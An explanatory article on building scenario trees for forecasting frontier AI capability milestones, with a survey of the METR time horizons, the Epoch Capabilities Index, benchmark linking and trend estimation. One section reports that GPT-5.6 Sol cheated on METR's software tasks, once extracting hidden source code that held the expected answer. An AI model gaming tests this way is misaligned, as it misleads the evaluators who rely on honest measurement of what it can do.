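# Scenario trees for frontier AI capability milestones

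## Scenario trees, benchmarks and capability milestones

A scenario tree is a diagram of possible futures. It starts from the present, splits at stated dates into two or more branches, and assigns a probability to each one. Planners in finance and electricity supply use scenario trees when they must commit money before they know future prices or demand. Scenario trees can also be drawn for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date. The unknown is how capable the best system will be next year and the year after, and the events of interest are milestones, which are stated levels of capability with uncertain arrival dates.

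Drawing this kind of tree requires a scale for measuring capability and a history of scores long enough to suggest how capability changes. Most of the difficulty for AI is that the scales are new and the score histories are short.

### The parts of a tree

The points in the drawing are nodes and the lines between them are branches. The root node represents the present. A stage is a date at which new information arrives and the tree may split. Every node after the root has exactly one parent, at the previous stage (*Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints*, 2026). A node with two or more children is a branch point. A scenario is a complete path from the root to a node at the last stage.

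Each branch has a conditional probability, which is the chance of moving to the child node once the world has reached its parent. The probabilities on the branches leaving a node sum to one. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a path gives the path probability, and adding the probabilities of all paths through a node gives the chance of reaching it.

Take an invented example. A milestone may fall in the second year from now, but not in the first. After one year progress looks either fast (probability 0.4) or slow (0.6). After a fast year the milestone falls in the second year with probability 0.7, and after a slow year with probability 0.2. That makes four paths:

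- fast, then crossed: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- fast, then not crossed: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
- slow, then crossed: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- slow, then not crossed: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The overall chance of crossing within two years is 0.28 + 0.12, or 40 percent.

Each node in a scenario tree represents the whole history leading to it, which Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel (2011) call an information state in *Scenario Trees and Policy Selection for Multistage Stochastic Programming using Machine Learning*. Different paths to the same capability score therefore end at different nodes. Some modellers merge such nodes into a lattice to save computation, which is safe only if what happens next does not depend on the path taken. That is doubtful for AI, since a sudden jump and a steady climb to the same score may lead to different expectations for the following year.

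Scenario trees grow quickly as stages and branches are added. *Scenarios for multistage stochastic programs* (Dupačová, Consigli and Wallace, 2000) gives the example of a four-stage tree with three, three, two and two branches per node, which has 36 scenarios. A tree with two branches per node at each of twenty stages would have more than a million. Defourny and colleagues observe that most modellers cut either the number of stages or the number of scenarios per stage.

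A scenario fan looks similar to a tree, but it consists of complete trajectories without any account of what is known at each stage (Pachón-García, Solà Vilalta and Heredia, 2026, *Scentree*). The tree in the example starts at one dot and branches to two, each of which branches again, so that four lines end at the right edge. In a fan of the same four futures, four separate lines leave the first dot and never meet again. The endpoints and their probabilities are the same, but at the one-year mark the tree has two dots and the fan has four, so anyone who has reached a dot on the fan already knows the final outcome. Dupačová and colleagues conclude that planning with a fan involves only two steps, however many periods it covers, with one decision before everything is revealed and one after.

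### Decisions taken in turn

Scenario trees come from multistage stochastic programming, a branch of mathematical optimisation for sequential decisions under uncertainty, where the planner observes something new between decisions. The worked example in *Scentree* is a retailer who orders stock at 0.85 a unit before demand is known and sells it at 1. The retailer pays 1.25 a unit for emergency supplies if stock runs short, and half of any leftover stock carries over to the next period. The best first order depends on what the retailer will be able to do later, and each later order can depend only on the demand seen so far.

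That restriction is called non-anticipativity, which *Multi-timescale Stochastic Programming with Applications in Power Systems* (2025) defines as the requirement that decisions cannot depend on future, unseen information. In a tree, if scenarios *k* and *l* have the same history up to stage *t*, the decision at stage *t* must be the same in both: x(*k*, *t*) = x(*l*, *t*). *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (2021) applies the rule to public health. When four scenarios pass through one node, the planner must choose a single allocation for all four at that node.

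Stages in a scenario tree correspond to the times when decisions are made and need not be equally spaced. According to Dupačová and colleagues, the first stage often covers a short period and the last stage covers several years. For a regulator with an annual review, the review dates are the natural stages.

Suppose such a regulator faces the invented tree above. A licensing scheme costs 10 units if work on it starts now, or 14 if it starts in a hurry a year from now. If the milestone arrives with no scheme in place, it causes 30 units of harm; with a scheme, it causes none. Never acting therefore leads to an average harm of 0.4 × 30 = 12 units, more than the 10 it costs to act now. If those were the only options, the regulator should act now.

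The regulator can also wait for the review. After a fast year, the expected harm is 0.7 × 30 = 21, so the regulator builds the late scheme, which costs 14. After a slow year, the expected harm is 6, so the regulator holds off. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.2, slightly less than that of acting at once.

If the regulator had used the fan, it would have underestimated the cost of waiting. In the fan, a year's delay reveals whether the milestone is coming, so the regulator would pay 14 if it is and nothing otherwise, for an average of 5.6. At these prices the mistake wouldn't change the decision, because waiting is cheaper than acting now in both the fan and the tree. If the early scheme cost 8 instead of 10, acting now would be cheaper in the tree, but a regulator using the fan would still wait.

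The answer is also sensitive to the chance of a fast first year. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the cost of waiting to exactly 10, which produces a tie. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel (2011) write in *Multistage stochastic programming* that decisions can be very sensitive to the parameters of the tree, which they call a critical issue for the whole approach.

### What the scales measure

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It can separate models only within a limited range of ability, because very weak models all score near zero (or at the level of guessing) and very strong ones all score near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, note that models now pass through that range so fast that a single benchmark cannot show a long-run trend. Two measures are designed to get around this problem.

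*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI capability in human working time. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. The paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, so o3 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person that long.

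o3's 110-minute time horizon does not mean that the model worked for 110 minutes, or that it could be trusted with shorter tasks. METR also publishes a horizon for 80 percent reliability, which is shorter for the same model. The original estimate used only tasks from software engineering or research, so the figure does not carry over to every kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges this limitation and begins to examine it with other benchmarks.

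The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks, 41 in one edition, into one number per model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. It jointly estimates a capability for each model, a difficulty for each benchmark, and a slope for how quickly each benchmark goes from hard to easy as capability rises. A model gets a higher ECI by doing better on harder benchmarks, even if other models were tested on different ones.

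Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index's units are a convention, chosen so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150. Ratios between scores are not meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one at 130. Ho and colleagues concede that one number per model is an oversimplification, and that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks without making it better in general.

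A milestone becomes usable in a tree once it is defined as a threshold on such a scale. "AI can do a week's work on its own" is too vague to date, but a given review can establish whether "the best published 50 percent time horizon reaches 40 hours" has happened. The growth rate can then be used to estimate the wait. Going from 10 hours to 40 takes two doublings, which is 14 months at METR's 2025 estimate of the long-run pace, one doubling every seven months, and eight months at the four-month pace that METR thought possible for 2024. On the ECI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a threshold 28 points higher is two years away if that pace holds.

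Even a sharp threshold needs rules for borderline cases. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 an ECI of 142.7, with a 90 percent interval from 140.9 to 143.7. If the milestone were 143, o1 would miss it on the central estimate, but its true score might well be high enough. Scores also change after publication. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and each estimate moved somewhat, generally within the earlier margin of error (METR 2026). A milestone definition should therefore specify the version of the scale and whether the central estimate or the lower bound has to meet the threshold.

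A benchmark threshold also does not directly measure what a government cares about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. Reaching a benchmark threshold is evidence only about the first of these dates, and only for the kind of task in the benchmark.

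### Four things called scenarios

Writers on AI use the word "scenario" for at least four different things. A tree with probabilities is one.

Another is a simulated distribution of dates. A modeller specifies how capability grows, runs the model thousands of times with different random draws or assumptions, and reports how often the milestone falls in each year. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that works this way. It takes assumptions about how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how training efficiency improves, and generates a distribution for how long the step from human-level to far more capable AI would take. Each run is a path, so the runs together form a fan, but a chart of the dates alone omits even the paths.

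A set of narratives without probabilities serves a different purpose. Sarma and colleagues at RAND want AI forecasts treated the way defence planners treat crises. Those planners prepare without first agreeing on the odds, and they pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review and researchers checked it, so it is better evidence of what the field discusses than of who is right.) Planning this way avoids an argument over numbers that nobody can defend, but without weights on the four paths, the regulator above cannot compare 10 with 9.2.

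Another approach is to write a single detailed story, which amounts to one path through a scenario tree with the other branches left out. The story is concrete, and narrative may be the better tool for thinking about breaks from trend that no extrapolation would produce. But a story can be improbable even when every step in it sounds probable. If it has ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, the probability of the whole path is about 11 percent.

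### What a tree adds to a trend line

Most quantitative claims about AI progress are simpler than any of these. They consist of one fitted line, extended into the future with an error band around it. The band shows the chance that capability will pass a threshold by a given date, but not how much of the uncertainty will be resolved by the next review.

The regulator's problem shows why that matters. In each row below, the milestone has a 40 percent chance of being reached in the second year, and acting now costs 10. The rows differ only in how informative the first year is. These figures are also invented.

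| What the first year reveals | Chance of crossing after a fast year | Chance of crossing after a slow year | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 12.0 | Act now |
| Something | 70% | 20% | 9.2 | Wait |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 5.6 | Wait |

An error band for the second year would be consistent with all of them. Which row is nearest the truth depends on the source of the uncertainty. If progress follows a steady drift and fast or slow years are mostly luck, a fast year is little evidence about the next one, but if nobody knows the drift itself, a fast year is a reason to expect another. To build a tree, the modeller has to take a position on this and specify which decisions can wait, and for what evidence. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set concrete triggers for reassessment, such as the first AI system that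 can complete a multiweek software project on its own.

A scenario tree needs more numbers than a trend line does, and the conditional probabilities are the hardest to estimate. Finance and energy planners still use trees routinely. Heitsch and Römisch, in *Scenario Tree Generation for Multi-stage Stochastic Programs*, build trees of demand and prices for a municipal power utility, and *A Distributed Algorithm for Multi-scale Multi-stage Stochastic Programs* (2021) uses scenario trees to plan new generating capacity. In AI forecasting, formal trees are rare, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published one fitted to benchmark data. Inconsistent data may be part of the reason. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones but became an audit of the evidence, because benchmark versions did not always keep the same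 scale and test conditions had changed over time.

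## What public AI benchmark records contain and omit

A public AI benchmark record lists models, dates and scores. To build a scenario tree from it, a modeller has to compare scores from different tests and years, which the public record makes difficult. It also helps to relate the scores to something that might explain their growth, such as the computing power used in training, but the record is weak there too.

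A benchmark score depends on the model and also on the version of the benchmark, the software that gives the model prompts and tools (the scaffold), the amount of computation the model may use while it works, and how its answers are marked. Changing any of these other factors can change the score of the same model.

### An audit of 62 systems

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa wanted to relate capability to training compute, the total computation used to train a model. Costa selected 62 AI systems and logged 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026: 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others, such as corrections, changes of method and cases where test material had leaked into training data. Of the systems, 27 are closed, meaning only the developer holds the model's parameters, and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

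| | Closed systems (27) | Open-weight systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a training-compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| Has a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Has both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both numbers, which is too few to establish the relationship that a tree with separate branches for fast and slow growth in compute would need. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. A modeller who treated these gaps as random would be assuming that the newest closed models resemble the older ones whose compute is known.

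The capability scores come from few sources. Costa counts 71 quantitative events, including benchmark results, field experiments and efficiency measurements, and 52 of them (73 percent) come from METR's current time-horizon programme. Twenty-six systems would produce 52 results if each had a 50 percent and an 80 percent horizon. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 events are as diverse as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources. A flaw in METR's tasks or curve fitting could therefore affect most of the record, so the 52 results are much weaker evidence than 52 independent ones would be.

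The audit is a preprint. Costa chose its sample of 62 systems partly for the compute analysis, so the percentages do not describe AI releases in general. The zero for open-weight systems probably also reflects the choice of benchmark version. The update log in METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists several open-weight models that METR measured in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. But Costa used only results from the benchmark version that METR introduced in January 2026.

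### Linking two versions of a benchmark

Benchmark linking means finding a rule that converts scores on an old version of a benchmark into scores on a new one, using systems with scores on both. Costa uses a simple form:

*g*(new score) = α + β × *g*(old score) + ε

Here *g* is the chosen scale, α is a constant shift, β is the slope and ε is the remaining error. For time horizons, *g* is the base-2 logarithm, so one unit is one doubling. If β equals 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and growth rates stay the same. If β is above 1, the new version stretches the scale, so the same models appear to improve faster.

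Costa finds a log-log slope of 1.206 (95 percent confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390) for seven systems with horizons on both METR's Time Horizon 1.0 and its replacement, Time Horizon 1.1. At that slope, a sixteenfold rise on the old version corresponds to a 28-fold rise on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old version would become 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models.

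Seven systems are too few to determine how large the stretch is. Across the interval, the same sixteenfold rise could correspond to anything from a 17-fold to a 47-fold rise. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculates that seven systems give an 80 percent chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25 percent, and a much lower chance of detecting a smaller difference. Detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 31 common systems for the METR link and 23 for a second pair of benchmarks in the audit, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Both figures are illustrative, because fewer systems would be enough if they were chosen to span the whole range of old scores.

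Existing data may allow a somewhat better link. METR re-estimated 14 of 33 models for the new version, twice as many as Costa used, though still fewer than 23. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, although they have wide error margins.

The second pair shows how much the slope depends on the choice of *g*. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor. Across six common systems, the slope is 1.312 in raw percentages, 1.984 in logarithms and 0.976 in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Depending on the scale, an analyst could report that MMLU-Pro widens the gaps between systems or leaves them almost unchanged. Log-odds suit percentages better because they allow for the limits at 0 and 100. But no choice of scale makes the two tests equivalent, because MMLU-Pro has different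 questions and requires more demanding reasoning.

### Fitting many benchmarks together

The ECI does without a separate link for each pair of tests. It uses a rescaled version of the method of Ho and colleagues, who fit all the benchmarks at once with this equation:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α*_b* × (*C_m* − *D_b*))

*C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α*_b* is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent.

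Ho and colleagues' scale rates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 4, the equation predicts scores of 12 percent for GPT-4 and 90 percent for GPT-5, so the benchmark separates them well. If its difficulty were 3.5, the predicted scores would be about 0 and 3 percent, and the same gap in capability would almost disappear from the scores.

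The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another. They choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on large parameter values. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

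A series of capability estimates can continue after a benchmark saturates, provided that enough models have scores on both the old benchmark and a harder replacement. Estimated capability accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. That agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because measures that both rise over time tend to correlate.

The joint fit doesn't correct flaws in the scores it uses. Ho and colleagues take many results from outside sources, which often tested different models with different scaffolds. Errors in a benchmark's questions limit the score that even a perfect model could reach. New benchmarks have few high scores, which probably makes the fit overestimate their difficulty. The method resembles standard item-response theory, a branch of educational testing, but uses the average score on each benchmark instead of the answer to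 each question. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence.

A single capability number also hides differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If the mix of benchmarks shifted towards coding, Claude's index scores could rise faster than its rivals'. Because every estimate comes from one joint fit, new results can also change the scores of old models.

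### The upper end of METR's scale

Time horizons have no maximum score, but METR can't measure them beyond the range of its tasks. To locate a model's limit, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper bound. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

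METR has warned on its tracker since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is therefore "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call such a value censored because only its lower limit is known. Recording it as exactly 16 hours would make progress appear to slow where the tasks run out, and omitting it would discard evidence of a high score. The usual solution is to fit a statistical model that allows the true value to be anywhere above 16 hours.

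Lower values have also changed. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme parameter values, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. A forecaster who downloaded the record in February would therefore have fitted different numbers for the same models than one who downloaded it in April. A fair backtest needs the version available on the forecast date.

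How evaluators score cheating can matter far more than that. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the horizon under each way of scoring these attempts. The last column applies the results to a 40-hour milestone.

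| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 40-hour milestone reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) | On the central estimate only |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Yes |

Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may cause some of the cheating. If a milestone definition doesn't specify how to score cheating attempts, it will remain unclear after the measurement whether the model reached the milestone.

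### Which models enter the record

Forecasters usually fit the frontier series, which keeps only the models that set a record when they were released. This biases the series upward because a model can set a record through lucky measurement error as well as ability. If five models all have a true horizon of 10 hours, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the highest of the five results will typically be about 15 hours. Testing only one model would not introduce this bias. Testing more models can therefore raise the frontier even if none of them is better than before.

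Keeping only the leading models also discards the spread of results, which a tree builder needs to estimate volatility. In January 2026, METR did not re-estimate some earlier models because they were far from the frontier at release, and others because they were no longer public or would have needed major changes to their scaffold. Omitting models behind the frontier was reasonable for METR's purpose, since they would hardly have changed the trend.

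Public benchmark records omit some strong models. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in early September 2026 the tracker had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A model may therefore cross a threshold before the records show any model doing so.

Companies also use unreleased models internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data about such models. With them included, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR attributes the difference to the unreleased models, according to Infobae's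 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The earlier figure is well within the 95 percent interval. Outsiders cannot properly check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### A statistical re-analysis of METR's data

The defects described so far concern the data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examine the curve that turns the data into hours. METR's original method fits this equation for each AI model *j*:

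log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α*_j* − β*_j* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a human *t* minutes. The equation implies that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from 2 to 4 minutes or from 4 to 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

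They propose two estimators. Model 1 replaces log₂(*t*) with a flexible curve *f*(log₂ *t*) that never falls, so longer tasks are never easier on average. All the AI models share this curve and one slope. Model 2 uses the same kind of curve but also gives each task its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve. It allows related tasks to be unusually hard or easy together, and repeated runs of one AI model on one task to have similar outcomes.

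In 83 percent of cases, an AI model either succeeded in all of those repeated runs of a task or failed in all of them, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the same number of independent runs would.

The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

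Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each method on four groups and scored its predictions on the fifth. Their baseline was a version of METR's equation with one slope for all AI models, which had beaten the original equation on 11 of 12 measures. Both new estimators had better average scores than the baseline on all 12. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models. The re-analysis therefore changes the estimates for GPT-4-era models much more than those for recent frontier models.

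Nguyen and Fithian also plot each AI model's ability, α*_j*, directly. After rescaling, these abilities are almost identical to METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its minutes are wrong. This supports using the chart to fit trends, but milestones are thresholds in hours, and converting ability into hours requires the curve. The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours, so no one can check whether the curve stays straight as far as a 40-hour milestone.

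Nguyen and Fithian's new estimators also take METR's human times as given. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid timing from its recruited engineers and used an expert's value instead.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

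In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated in October 2026 that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. The two figures come from different models and different tasks, and OpenAI's are internal estimates. The overall rate also depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models.

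METR has since begun to extend its scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new METR evaluations of public models. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

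Longer tasks address the shortage of tasks above 16 hours, but they also change the scale again. Combining horizons from before and after November therefore requires a new conversion between the two scales. If the noise is similar to last time, a precise conversion will take about 30 models measured on both scales.

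## Estimating a trend from a short series

Even if all the scores in a benchmark record were comparable, a modeller would still need to estimate the drift (average growth per year) and the volatility (how far growth typically strays from that average) before building a tree. There is little data for estimating either. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) counts only 11 models that set a record when they came out.

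### Scales on which growth is steady

Means and variances help with forecasting only if they stay about the same over time, and in a trending series they don't. Five of METR's frontier horizons from 2023 to 2025 are 3.5, 60, 121, 214 and 320 minutes. Their mean is 144 minutes and their standard deviation is 126, but neither helps predict the next model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after the last of the five. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, which raises the mean to 240 minutes.

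The growth rate may be more stable than the level. Forecasters study it by converting the scores to a scale on which equal steps represent equal progress, then taking differences between consecutive scores.

For time horizons, that scale is the base-2 logarithm, on which exponential growth becomes a straight line.

Percentages are usually converted to log-odds, also called logits. Going from 90 to 95 percent halves the number of failures, and in log-odds it is as large a step as going from 50 to 68 percent. Scores at the extremes need care before conversion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) rescales the raw scores on one coding benchmark so that pure guessing counts as 0 and the best attainable score as 1. On a hypothetical test where guessing yields 25 percent and faulty questions cap the score at 95, a raw 60 percent becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50 percent. The ECI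 needs neither transformation because its equation already puts capability on a log-odds scale.

Differencing then removes the trend in the level. AI models come out at irregular intervals, so each difference also has to be compared with the time between the two releases. But differencing magnifies measurement error. If METR overestimates one model's horizon, the step up to that model is too large and the step after it is too small.

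The apparent shape of growth also depends on the choice of scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the nearly straight ECI chart and the steeply curving chart of time horizons are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. "Exponential" therefore describes growth measured in minutes of human work, and does not settle how fast capability grows in any deeper sense.

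### A trend line or a random walk

Two simple models can describe a series that rises steadily on its transformed scale. In the first, the scores scatter around a fixed line:

*y*(*t*) = *a* + μ*t* + *e*(*t*)

Here *y* is the transformed score, μ is the drift and *e* is a separate random error for each observation. In the second model, a random walk with drift, each score builds on the last one:

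*y*(*t* + Δ) = *y*(*t*) + μΔ + σ√Δ × *z*

Δ is the time between scores, σ is the volatility and *z* is a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the random part grows in proportion to time, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of time and σ is measured in doublings per square root of a year.

The two trend models imply different forecasts after a surprise. Suppose a new AI model's horizon is one doubling above expectations. If the fixed line is right, the excess is temporary, and the next model's horizon should be closer to the line. If the random walk is right, progress continues from the new level, and every later forecast moves up by one doubling.

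A real series of AI results probably contains both temporary deviations from the trend, such as a lucky measurement, and lasting ones, such as the gain from a better training method that stays in use.

A short series can't show whether a fixed line or a random walk is the better model. If equally spaced scores scatter independently around a fixed line, consecutive differences have a correlation of −0.5, because each error raises one difference and lowers the next. In a random walk the correlation is 0. The standard error of an estimated correlation is roughly 1/√*n* for *n* differences, so with four differences it is 0.5, as large as the gap between the two models. With sixteen differences, the gap would be two standard errors. Even then, an analyst could mistake a random walk for a fixed line, because measurement error would make the random walk's correlation negative too.

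### How the forecast error grows

In a random walk, the natural estimate of drift is the total rise divided by the time it took, or (*y*_last − *y*_first)/*T* for a series covering *T* years. The intermediate scores cancel out, so they affect only the estimate of volatility.

A forecast *h* years ahead adds *h* times the estimated drift to the latest score. It can be wrong for two reasons.

- The future brings new random shocks. Over *h* years their variance adds up to σ²*h*.
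- The estimated drift is itself off, because past shocks affected it. Over *T* years those shocks have variance σ²*T*, and dividing their sum by *T* leaves a variance of σ²/*T*. The forecast multiplies this error by *h*, so its variance becomes σ²*h*²/*T*.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

forecast variance = σ² × (*h* + *h*²/*T*)

The first term is larger until the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, after which the second is larger. With less than three years of data, most of the uncertainty in a five-year forecast comes from the drift estimate.

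This formula is standard in technology forecasting. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used it in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), which treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. They faced the same shortage of data, with perhaps only a few decades of yearly prices for a single technology, so they pooled 53 technologies. For each one, they went back to past dates, estimated drift and volatility from the preceding few years, forecast later costs and recorded the errors.

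Those errors are not directly comparable, because some technologies are far more erratic than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility. If the random walk is right, the rescaled errors should all follow one distribution, whose width depends only on *h* and *T*. The formula can then be tested on thousands of errors together, which the data from any single technology would not allow. The errors matched the predicted distribution better when Farmer and Lafond allowed successive changes in cost to be correlated, which widens the forecasts.

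Pooling would be less effective for AI benchmarks. Twenty benchmarks that test the same models don't provide twenty independent histories, because one strong model raises scores on all of them at once.

The random walk also assumes that progress comes in many ordinary steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million records of electronic components. In three-year windows that began with a substantial advance in the best available products, the first year supplied an average of 79 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Even growth would give 33 percent, although choosing windows that begin with an advance makes the first-year share higher than it would be in randomly chosen windows. If AI progress also comes in jumps, a short series that misses them will make volatility look too low, and one that catches a jump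 may make it look too high.

### A worked example with five models

This example applies the formula to the five horizons above, which come from METR's January 2026 table, before its March correction. They are a subset chosen for teaching, and a serious estimate would also use the other models METR measured in the same period, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

| Model | Release date | Horizon (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm |
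|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 8.32 |

The logarithm rises by 6.51 in 986 days, or 2.70 years. The drift is therefore 6.51/2.70 = 2.41 doublings a year, or one doubling every five months.

The volatility estimate uses the difference between each step and the rise that the drift predicts for the same number of days. Each difference is squared and divided by the length of the gap in years, then the four results are added and divided by three. The divisor is three because the drift is estimated from the same four steps, which leaves only three independent differences.

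| Step | Days | Actual doublings | Predicted doublings | Squared difference per year of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 4.10 | 4.71 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 3.26 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.07 |

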